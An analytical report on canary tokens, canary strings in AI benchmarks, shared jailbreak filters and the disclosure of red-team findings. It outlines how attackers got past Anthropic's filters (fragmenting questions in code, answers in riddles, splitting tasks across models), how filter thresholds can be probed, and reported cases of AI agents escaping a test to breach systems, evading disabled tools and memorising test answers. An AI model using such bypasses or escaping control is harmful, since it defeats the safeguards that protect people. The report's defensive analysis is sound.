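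A canary token can't help if the intruder uses a real key first. In May 2026, after an attack through malicious npm packages, Grafana Labs replaced many of its credentials but missed one. Attackers used it to enter the company's repositories and then demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* confirms that the attackers downloaded the company's code but did not alter it.

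These cases can't show how many intruders canaries deter. Someone who finds a key and decides not to risk using it sets off no alert, so they include only people who used the key they found.

### Tokens for AI agents

Tracebit, a security company that sells canaries, has run AI agents against a test AWS environment. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) reports on 951 attacks by ten models. Agents that gained administrator privileges took 14 minutes on average. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a canary gave a warning first, typically eight minutes before the first critical action. Thinkst says some of its own alerts can take 30 minutes to arrive, which would be too late to stop an attack this fast.

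Cox (2026) reports in *Context bombs* that merely telling an agent it might face deception made the worst outcomes significantly less likely. Cox adds that defenders can't use this, because they don't write the attacker's instructions. But if canaries became common, attackers might have to write the warning themselves to stop their agents from setting off alerts. Their agents would then attack more cautiously and, on this evidence, do less damage.

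In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI recommended planted credentials, arguing that an agent unsure whether a key is safe to use will work more slowly. The talk, quoted in Cox (2026), *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, was about an incident in which AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) provides the best evidence that doubt about which targets are canaries can deter attackers. Tracebit planted a fake security report that described real targets as canaries. Four models achieved at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

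Tracebit, a vendor, ran this test in its own laboratory, and the agents had read a report stating that the targets were traps, which would affect them much more than a general suspicion. Better models were also harder to fool. When Tracebit combined the report with eight other tricks, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs. Like a fake honeypot, the report would stop deterring attackers if every network had one. Real canaries don't have this weakness, because an attacker who ignores the risk will sometimes trigger one.

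Some new tokens are meant only for AI agents. Many agents read a configuration file that lists the outside tools they can use through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) introduced a free token that adds a fake entry to this file. The owner can choose to be alerted when an agent connects to the fake service, or only when it tries to use one of the service's tools. Thinkst recommends the second setting for organisations that already use MCP, to reduce false alarms.

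Thinkst also found that a coding assistant would contact the false service by another route when the organisation had disabled MCP. This helps employers detect agents that get round their restrictions, but it also means that an alert may come from an employee's assistant rather than an intruder.

Other tokens detect leaks from an agent's own working text. An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent reveal its credentials. Chauhan and Revankar put decoy credentials in the text the agent can see, and scan its replies for them. With one real credential and four decoys, an attacker who extracts one at random has an 80% chance of getting a decoy. That protection is lost if anything in the text reveals which credential the agent really uses. In a small set of scenarios that they call preliminary, their detector caught every leaked decoy and raised no false alarms.

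### When one supplier's tokens are everywhere

The break-even share applies only if the attacker can't tell a canary from a real key. But tokens from one supplier may share recognisable features, as honeypots running the same program do, and attackers gain more from writing a test for those tokens as they become more widely used.

Some free canary tokens have already lost value in this way. Grafana Labs says that a common key-checking program recognises and skips them, so they raise no alert. An intruder ran that program against the company's keys in April 2025, but Grafana Labs had paid for a version of the tokens that the program did not recognise, so the check raised an alert that the free tokens would have missed.

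Suppose 20% of the keys thieves find are canaries, and thieves can recognise 90% of those. After they discard the ones they recognise, only 2.4% of the remaining keys are canaries, far below the 10% break-even, so thieves start using stolen keys again. A particular make of token can therefore lose value as it becomes common, even if canaries in general do not. Its owners may be slow to notice, because they would also expect few alerts if the tokens were deterring thieves.

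In the same example, thieves would stop again if about 44% of the canaries were of kinds they could not recognise. Each organisation that plants a different kind therefore helps protect the others, including those that still use the familiar one. Grafana Labs advises mixing keys, documents, links and email addresses. Suppliers also keep adding new kinds. Thinkst, which had offered free AWS keys since 2017, announced another type of AWS decoy in *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025).

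Organisations can also tailor tokens to their own systems. Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, compared 32 tokens tailored to four fictional organisations with 32 built from a standard template. Simulated scanners flagged 13% of the tailored tokens and 39% of the template ones. The study used no real attackers and replaced human judges with a set of rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Tailoring may matter more against AI attackers. Tracebit's *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers* concedes that AI can sift large amounts of data and pick out older canaries that don't match their surroundings.

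### Canary strings in AI test sets

Canary strings in AI test sets share a name with canary tokens but rely on AI developers' cooperation. In 2022 the makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, put a unique string in their files so that developers could remove any document containing it from their training data. This was meant to stop models from doing well by memorising the answers. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that many later test sets reused the BIG-bench string so that developers who already filtered for it would exclude those test sets too.

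To partly check whether developers comply, outsiders can test whether a model can recite the string. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could, as could two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably. Reciting the string strongly suggests that the training data included documents containing it, but does not prove that the data included the test questions, because people also put the string in blog posts about the tests.

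*Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that Dave Orr confirmed that Google searches its training data for the contents of tests rather than for the canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method because it also finds questions copied without the string. The commenter would still have preferred to use both. Searching for contents misses any test that the developer didn't think to look for, which the string might have caught.

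According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic uses both methods, but some test material still got into the training data, including reworded questions and solutions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. In one answer, the model's working led to 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237, which suggests that it had memorised the answer. Anthropic attributes some of the failures to differences in formatting and asks people who write tests or publish models' answers to attach canary strings.

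A developer that filters documents containing the canary string out of its training data gets a more trustworthy score for its own model, whatever its competitors do. But a fair comparison between models requires every developer to do this. If each of five developers had an independent 80% chance of filtering properly, the chance that all five did so would be only 33%. The string becomes more useful as more developers comply, but a developer that ignores it may score higher than those that comply.

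A canary string can also be evidence of a leak, without anyone's cooperation. *AgentFairBench* (2026) publishes its string online, attaches it to every question in an unpublished part of the test, and searches models' answers for exact and near copies. If a model recites the string although its developers never had access to the public files, the private questions have probably leaked. Few developers could show that they never had access, since they collect training data from all over the web. A separate string used only in the private questions would give clearer evidence.

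## Jailbreak filters shared by many AI services

AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. To catch jailbreaks, developers add a filter, which is a second AI system that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks any that appear to involve forbidden help. The same filter can be used with hundreds of models.

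### Training a filter and placing it

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its filters. Staff first write a constitution, a list in plain English of what to allow and what to block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and a model generates new attacks from descriptions of known ones. The filter, itself a language model, is trained on all this material to distinguish what to allow from what to block. When a new danger appears, staff can change the constitution and generate new examples.

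An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer. Anthropic's output filter rescores the answer after each new word or piece of a word, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found ways past this pair. They scattered a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program, so that each piece looked harmless to the input filter. They also had the model answer in riddles or code words, which the output filter couldn't interpret without the question. Anthropic then tried a single filter that checks each answer together with its question.

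Another kind of filter, called a probe, runs beside the model and applies a simple formula to the numbers that the model computes while it writes. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about a 20,000th of the computation of a small separate filter. Developers can therefore run a probe on everything and send only doubtful cases to a filter that needs more computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also discusses this arrangement for Google's models. In Anthropic's version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter.

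### Missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests

A filter scores each exchange and blocks those that reach a threshold set by its developer. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. For its first public test, Anthropic set the threshold so low that the filter would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Some 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

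Sharma and colleagues then built a version that people could use. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human red-teamers had attacked only the earlier version, which refused nearly half of all requests.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested four later systems on people. They counted a bypass as serious if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

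| | Separate input and output filters | One filter for the whole exchange | Cheap filter, then a better one | Probe, then probe and filter together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious bypasses | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Serious bypasses per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
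| Computing cost (first system = 100) | 100 | 150 | 28 | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious bypasses are so small. If the newest system were as easy to beat as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and the rewards and questions changed between tests. Bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most forbidden questions in a field) for the third system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some using automated tools.

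Anthropic went back to blocking more when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin larger than ever before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with the filters on was about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.8.

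SC Media reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts at simple hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. People seeking a bounty made about 100,000 attempts to break the filters in 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. That result is still consistent with a universal jailbreak taking about 330 hours to find. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

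Better training can reduce wrong refusals without simply moving the filter's threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a more detailed constitution and a retrained filter cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The company says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't report how often the filter misses attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection.

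Developers choose different levels of strictness for their models' refusals. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models on the same test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

### One bypass for many services

Filters fail because attackers study them. As Cunningham and colleagues note, attackers typically find new ways past defences that once worked. This would happen even to a filter used by only one service, if that service was worth attacking. In all the red-team results above, a company pays people to attack one system, and the number of services using it stays the same.

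Rarity-dependence requires something more. One service's filter must become less safe because other services use it too. Suppose that a bypass takes C hours to find. If k services share the filter, an attacker who finds a bypass opens all of them for C. If each service has its own filter, and beating one teaches him nothing about the rest, opening them all costs up to kC. Anthropic's red-teamers found one serious bypass of the newest system in 1,736 hours. With that figure for C, ten services would cost an attacker 1,736 hours if they shared the filter and 17,360 if they did not. (One bypass is very little to estimate from, and the true C could be as low as about 300 hours.)

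Attackers will break a filter only if the access they gain is worth the effort. If access to each service is worth 200 hours of an attacker's time, a service with its own filter is never worth attacking. Eight services that share a filter are together worth 1,600 hours, which is still too little, so they are as safe as Mac users were when Macs were rare. When a ninth service adopts the filter, the total reaches 1,800 hours, and an attacker has reason to break it for all nine.

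The number of services that use a filter can be a misleading guide to how many attackers it attracts, because services differ so much in size. A filter on one very popular service may attract more attackers than a filter on 100 small ones. Many firms also build their own products on a hosted model such as Fable 5, so one developer's filter may already protect thousands of services.

The kC calculation applies to an attacker who gains from every service he jailbreaks, such as someone who sells jailbreaks or tricks companies' chatbots into disclosing customer records, but not to someone who wants instructions for one weapon. That attacker needs only one service, so if ten services use different filters, he looks for the weakest. If the time needed to beat each filter is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3,472 hours, the average filter takes 1,736 hours, but the weakest of the ten takes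 about 316 on average. Against this attacker, the ten services would do better to share an average filter than to each build their own.

An attacker can also switch to a model that has no filter. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case to show how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. When other models freely give the same help, a filter on one model only moves attackers to the others.

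Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes attackers using two models together. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that each required an exploit for a known vulnerability. They never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they split the work into harmless-looking requests and had a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, in which case these sessions are weak evidence against the filter.

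For this kind of misuse, each new service that adopts a filter leaves attackers with one fewer alternative, so total harm can keep falling until the last service adopts one. But an attacker who finds a bypass for a shared filter can use it on every service with that filter and undo the reduction in harm.

### Whether separate filters fail together

The figure of kC assumes that separate filters fail independently. Let *t* be the chance that a bypass of one filter also works on another. If the attacker tries his first bypass on every service and looks for a new one wherever it fails, opening all k costs on average

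C · [1 + (k − 1)(1 − t)].

For ten services, this is 10C when *t* is 0, 4.6C when *t* is 0.6, and 1.9C when *t* is 0.9. When *t* is close to 1, the services gain almost nothing from having different filters.

Security engineers have long debated the danger of running the same software on most of the world's computers, since one exploit can then work nearly everywhere, though one patch can also fix nearly everything. Researchers now study a similar question in AI, which they call algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the basic result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave everyone worse off, because they all make the same mistakes. An AI service that simply buys the best jailbreak filter on the market is in this position.

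Buying filters from two different suppliers may not help much, because both filters might miss many of the same attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although no connection between them has been publicly reported.

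The 60% figure can't be used as an estimate of *t*. A filter only blocks or allows, so two filters that miss the same attack always give the same wrong answer. The relevant rate is how often the second filter misses an attack that the first has missed, which Kim and colleagues did not set out to measure. Random picking is also a low baseline for agreement, since many questions have one tempting wrong answer that two unrelated models would both choose.

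*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives even higher figures. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the errors (forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0) of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But two people who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1, because the outcomes are the same for both. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the events rather than from similarity between the models. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes.

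The closest evidence on filters comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran a probe and two separate filters on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. The two filters differed mainly in size, and their scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger filter's. Combining the probe with the larger filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters. A probe works on the internal numbers of the model it protects, so two services with different models can't use exactly the same probe, even if they share everything else. This gives some reason to expect *t* to be lower for probes than for separate filters. But all three detectors came from one company and were trained on much the same data, so the result can't show how alike different companies' filters are.

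No study appears to have measured how a filter's performance changes with the share of services that use it. The claim that jailbreak filters are rarity-dependent therefore rests on the reasoning above and on indirect evidence. A direct test would compare services that adopted the same filter at different dates, but few companies would publish the necessary records. Measuring *t* would be much easier, because companies could test whether the bypasses red-teamers have found for one firm's filter also work on other firms' filters.

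Shared mistakes also affect people with harmless requests. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. Similarly, every AI service may refuse a virologist whose work looks dangerous to one filter.

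### What a filter gains from many users

A widely used filter brings in more reports of attacks, and a single repair protects every service that uses it, but a bypass found at one service can also make the filter stricter for all the others. For example, Amazon's report on Fable 5 led the US government to restrict exports of the model on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The restrictions ended on 30 June, and all users got the repaired version, which also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

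This example uses invented numbers to show when faster repair outweighs the reuse of bypasses across services. Suppose each service's attackers find a bypass once every ten years on average, and that it works on every service with the same filter. A bypass goes unnoticed for 100 days if one service uses the filter, 10 days if ten do and two days if 50 do, because more staff are looking. Repair then takes either 14 days or two days, regardless of how many services use the filter. In the rows with pooled testing, the services also pay jointly for red-teaming, which finds half of the bypasses before attackers do when ten services contribute, and 80% when 50 do.

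| Days a year on which each service is open to attack | 1 service | 10 services | 50 services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in 14 days | 11.4 | 24 | 80 |
| Repair in 14 days, pooled testing | 11.4 | 12 | 16 |
| Repair in 2 days | 10.2 | 12 | 20 |
| Repair in 2 days, pooled testing | 10.2 | 6 | 4 |

Faster reports alone do not make a shared filter safer than separate ones, because ten times as many services bring ten times as many bypasses. That cancels the benefit of noticing each bypass ten times sooner, and each one still stays open during the repair. In this example, sharing makes each service safer only with both quick repair and pooled testing. More generally, k services gain from sharing if it reduces the number of bypasses per service, multiplied by the time each stays open, to less than 1/k of its value with separate filters. Even in the worst case in the table, the filter is rarity-dependent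 only in the weak form, because a service without a filter is open every day of the year.

Developers are trying to fix jailbreaks faster. OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, deploys a countermeasure and tests again, and it checked GPT-6 Astra, a later model, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Anthropic promises to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and is setting up a team to watch for reports day and night. Both companies also reuse filters among their own models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with Fable 5's biology safeguards, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.6's existing safeguards when it updated the model in August. One fix can therefore protect several models if the developer applies it to all of them.

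Sharing a filter lets small companies split the high cost of testing it. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about a million dollars. Few small companies could afford this alone, but 50 of them could cover it with $21,000 each. The comparison of C with kC understates the benefit of sharing if it assumes that every service could build an equally good filter alone. For many small services, the realistic alternative is to have no filter or one that an attacker can beat in an afternoon.

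Companies that share filters would need to agree on which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. None of the four scores measures how many AI services the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that worked on 50 companies' services could get the same initial score as one that worked on a single company's, although staff could raise the score afterwards.

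People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Services that pooled their reports would have to settle such disputes before they could count jailbreaks.

Academic work may not supply the missing testing and repair, because researchers have more to gain from attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. At security conferences, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one. Zhang argues that an attack needs to succeed only once to be worth publishing, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against every attack they can think of, on many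 models and with little overhead. A filter that everybody uses should attract even more attack papers, because breaking it gets more attention. Those papers help the filter's users if the researchers report the flaws to the supplier and the supplier can fix them.

The count is weak evidence about jailbreak filters in particular. The one review devoted to them cites 58 papers on defences and 35 on attacks, though Zhang points out that reviews of a defensive method naturally cite more defences. Companies also keep much of their defensive work private, so publications understate it. Zhang accepts, for some young subjects, the objection that a field has to understand attacks before it can stop them. He also grants that getting existing defences into use, which shared filters would make easier, may be the harder problem.

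### Hosted and downloadable filters

How quickly attackers break a shared filter also depends on where they can practise. A hosted filter runs on its supplier's computers, so attackers can test it only by sending requests that the supplier can record. Anthropic's red-teamers needed 198,000 attempts for one serious bypass. If a supplier closed each account after 20 attempts, an attacker would need 9,900 accounts to make that many. Attackers can run a downloadable filter on their own machines, where nobody else sees their attempts. At ten attempts a second, 198,000 would take five and a half hours. They can also examine the filter's internal workings to find which changes to a request lower the request's score.

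An attacker who practises in private still needs the main model to understand the disguised request and answer it well, and disguises make that harder. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce performance less.

Suppliers of hosted filters increasingly look for attacks that are spread over many requests. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find such attacks. It says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse more requests from users flagged as possible risks.

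*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another check of this kind, in which Claude is told after each answer to judge whether the conversation was safe. On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These detection rates don't account for attacks that both the check and the classifier missed. Since June, the check has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found, and Anthropic has used the results to improve its other filters.

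This kind of monitoring can become weaker when many services adopt the same filter but each runs its own copy and keeps its own records. An attacker who divides 198,000 attempts among 50 services makes only 3,960 at each, which is much less noticeable, and can then use the bypass on all 50. If one supplier hosts the filter for everyone, it can see the whole campaign, but it also holds records of what the users of all 50 services ask.

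Downloadable filters have advantages too. A service can run one without sending its users' conversations to another company, independent researchers can test it freely, and an owner can retrain a copy so it differs from everyone else's. But a supplier can repair a hosted filter for all its users at once, while a downloadable one stays broken wherever the owner hasn't installed the new version. Many owners will probably be slow to update, as many honeypot operators are. Each repair also lets attackers compare the new version with the old one, which can show them what to try on services that haven't updated.

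## Keeping red-team methods and findings secret

When a company's red-teamers find a way past its jailbreak filter, the company can repair the filter quietly, warn other companies that may have the same weakness, or publish the method. It faces similar choices about sharing the other things that red-teaming uses or produces.

| What the company holds back | What somebody could gain from it | How it can get out without a leak |
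|---|---|---|
| An attack method | A working bypass, until the company repairs the flaw | Attackers find the same method |
| Test results | A guide to which weaknesses to work on | Outsiders run their own tests |
| Test questions | Better scores, for a developer that trains its model on them | Developers see the questions when their models take the test |
| The threshold at which a filter blocks | Knowledge of how far a request can go | Attackers use trial and error |
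| The existence of a safeguard | A chance to avoid it or prepare for it | Attackers set it off |

Some of these secrets are hard to keep. An attacker who can make a request slightly more or less suspicious at will can search for a filter's threshold by repeatedly testing the middle of the range that must contain it. Each attempt halves that range, so ten attempts narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Other secrets may not be worth keeping. In the Tularosa study, professional red-teamers who had read a warning about decoys did no better against them than those who had not.

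### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limit

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the principle that only the key should have to stay secret. One practical reason for it is that keys are easy to replace. An army can change a lost key the same day, but if it relies on the secret design of its cipher machine and that design leaks, it has to replace every machine.

A jailbreak filter doesn't meet Kerckhoffs's standard because it has no key. What it blocks depends entirely on its design and the numbers it learned in training, and an attacker with a copy can search for a bypass in private. Retraining the filter is the nearest thing to changing a key, but it takes longer, and the new version may miss the same attacks. A company that follows Kerckhoffs would therefore assume that attackers will eventually get a copy and have other protection ready.

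It could still keep the filter secret in the meantime. The principle tells designers not to rely on a secret design, but it doesn't require them to publish the design or every flaw they find. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, similarly wrote that people who favour disclosure do not recommend disclosing everything.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Byrden was responding to a paper by Peter Swire, an American law professor. Computer experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, but a popular slogan in the Second World War was "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004) asked in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message announcing the paper, how disclosure could both improve security and harm it.

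Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's view that whether disclosure helps security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire named the four combinations of these effects, and the AI examples here are new.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the fact that AI companies filter requests about chemical weapons | Open source: a flaw in a free filter that attackers already exploit |
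| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of a company's decoys | Information sharing: a new jailbreak that works on several companies' models |

The hardest decisions concern information that helps both attackers and defenders, such as a new jailbreak. Swire concluded that secrecy suits an army, which knows who its own people are and can order them to improve their defences. Disclosure does more good when a product has many users and nobody can warn only the friendly ones or make them act. A hosted AI model is closer to the army's case, because the developer can fix it for everyone without announcing the flaw. People who have downloaded a model are mostly unknown to its developer, so a public warning may be the only one that reaches them.

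Swire also asked why secrecy works less well for computers than for military bases. Many tricks work best against the first attack. How long they keep working depends on how often attacks repeat, how much attackers learn from each one, and how much they share with one another. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends blog, calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks these quantities as high or low without giving numbers.

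A secret is less likely to last the more often attackers have a chance to discover it, as two examples with invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an AI service receives 2,000 hostile requests a day, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret blind spot in its filter, such as a file format the filter doesn't read. The secret has an 82% chance of lasting a day, a 25% chance of lasting a week and a 0.2% chance of lasting 30 days. By comparison, a military base that is attacked twice a year, with a 10% chance each time that the attack reveals its secret, has an 81% chance of keeping it all year.

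The number of attackers who know about the blind spot also depends on whether they share what they find. If the 2,000 requests come from 400 attackers who never talk to each other, only one or two of them are likely to know about it after a week. If they post their discoveries in a shared forum, there is a 75% chance that all 400 know by then.

A company can slow this down by closing the accounts of repeat attackers and refusing requests without explaining why. It has much less control over what attackers tell one another. Secrecy is more useful against an attack that is hard to repeat. An intruder trying to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, may get only one chance before being locked out, so a hidden alarm could be decisive.

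Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's view that computer and physical security are the same in kind. He argued that people notice when somebody steals their chair, but may not know whether somebody has hacked them. The theft of a secret is just as hard to notice, because its owner still has a copy. The owner may keep relying on a secret that attackers have known for months.

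### How sharing erodes a secret

Probing is one way to lose a secret, and telling people is another. Let *p* be the chance that any one holder leaks the secret while it still matters, and let *k* be the number of holders. If leaks are independent, the secret survives with probability

(1 − p)^k.

| Number of holders | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret survives if each holder leaks with probability 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
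| Secret survives if each holder leaks with probability 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| Secret survives if each holder leaks with probability 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |

A safeguard that works only while its design is secret is rarity-dependent, because each company that adopts it could leak the design. Suppose 200 companies could use such a safeguard, and each adopter has a 1% chance of leaking its design. Each adopter keeps 61% of the protection on average if 50 companies adopt it, but only 13% if all 200 do.

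Independence means that a leak by one holder doesn't change the chance of a leak by another. Real leaks often have a common cause. If all 200 companies kept the secret on the same file-sharing service, and a break-in there was the only danger, the information would have a 99% chance of staying secret. But *p* may rise above 1% as the number of holders grows, because people may take less care when nobody could trace a leak to them. If it rose to 2%, the chance that all 200 holders would keep the secret would fall from 13% to under 2%.

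The number of people who know a secret matters, as well as the number of companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, often receives confidential information from the models' developers. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few of its own staff may see. By the figures above, cutting the number of people who know a secret from 200 to 50 makes it more than four times as likely to stay secret.

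Anyone who holds other people's secrets is also a target. METR (2026) reported in its August security update that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used up a lot of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

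### Whom to tell about a flaw

The case for keeping an attack method secret is weak if attackers would soon find it themselves, which depends on how many flaws there are. Anthropic's red-teamers found one serious bypass of its newest filter system in 1,736 hours. If that was the only one, criminals who put in as many hours each month would probably find it within a month or two. Secrecy would gain little time, and a repair would solve the problem. If there are a hundred such bypasses, criminals will probably find a different one first. Publishing an unrepaired method would then save each of them about 1,736 hours, while repairing it would remove only one bypass in a hundred. Nobody knows how many bypasses there are, so neither side can settle this part of the argument.

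Secrecy also depends on defenders being able to get the information they need privately. The usual procedure for software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the supplier, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that of 264 companies selling AI products, 96 (36%) offered no way to report a flaw and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. When policies said whether they covered a type of flaw, they included prompt injection 71% of the time and jailbreaks only 27%.

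Model developers were more likely than other companies to state which AI flaws they wanted to hear about. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a small company's product may therefore do best to report it to the developer of the underlying model. But that won't help if the flaw is in the small company's own instructions or filter. Piao and colleagues mention proposals for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass reports to every affected company.

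That last proposal makes the secret harder to keep. If a finder warns 50 companies and each has a 1% chance of leaking the method before the repair is ready, the chance that it gets out early is 39%. If the finder warns only five model developers, the chance is 5%. Warning the developers first makes sense when they can repair the flaw for all their customers.

Supporters of disclosure argue that private reports are easy to ignore. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier team that told several companies how invisible characters could mislead their language software. The team got little response, and most of the model providers did not fix the problem at the time. Setting a publication date gives a company a reason to act, but this works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. A company may be able to make a jailbreak harder without ever stopping it completely, and the date may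 arrive before it has a working fix.

Publishing a method also lets other people test whether a bypass of one company's filter works on another's, which would help supply the figure missing from the argument about shared filters. A company can provide some of this benefit without publishing a working attack. It can disclose that it found a serious flaw, how long the flaw lasted and whether the repair held, and give the method only to companies that agree to test their own filters with it.

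### When every developer keeps quiet

Keeping findings secret is less attractive when every developer does it. Suppose ten developers' systems have the same flaw, and each developer's red team has a 30% chance of finding it before criminals do. A developer that shares its findings publishes them, so all ten can fix the flaw. The table leaves out what criminals learn from the publication.

| Developers who keep their findings secret | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
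|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a secretive developer learns of the flaw in time | – | 97% | 88% | 51% | 30% |
| Chance that a sharing developer learns of the flaw in time | 97% | 96% | 83% | 30% | – |

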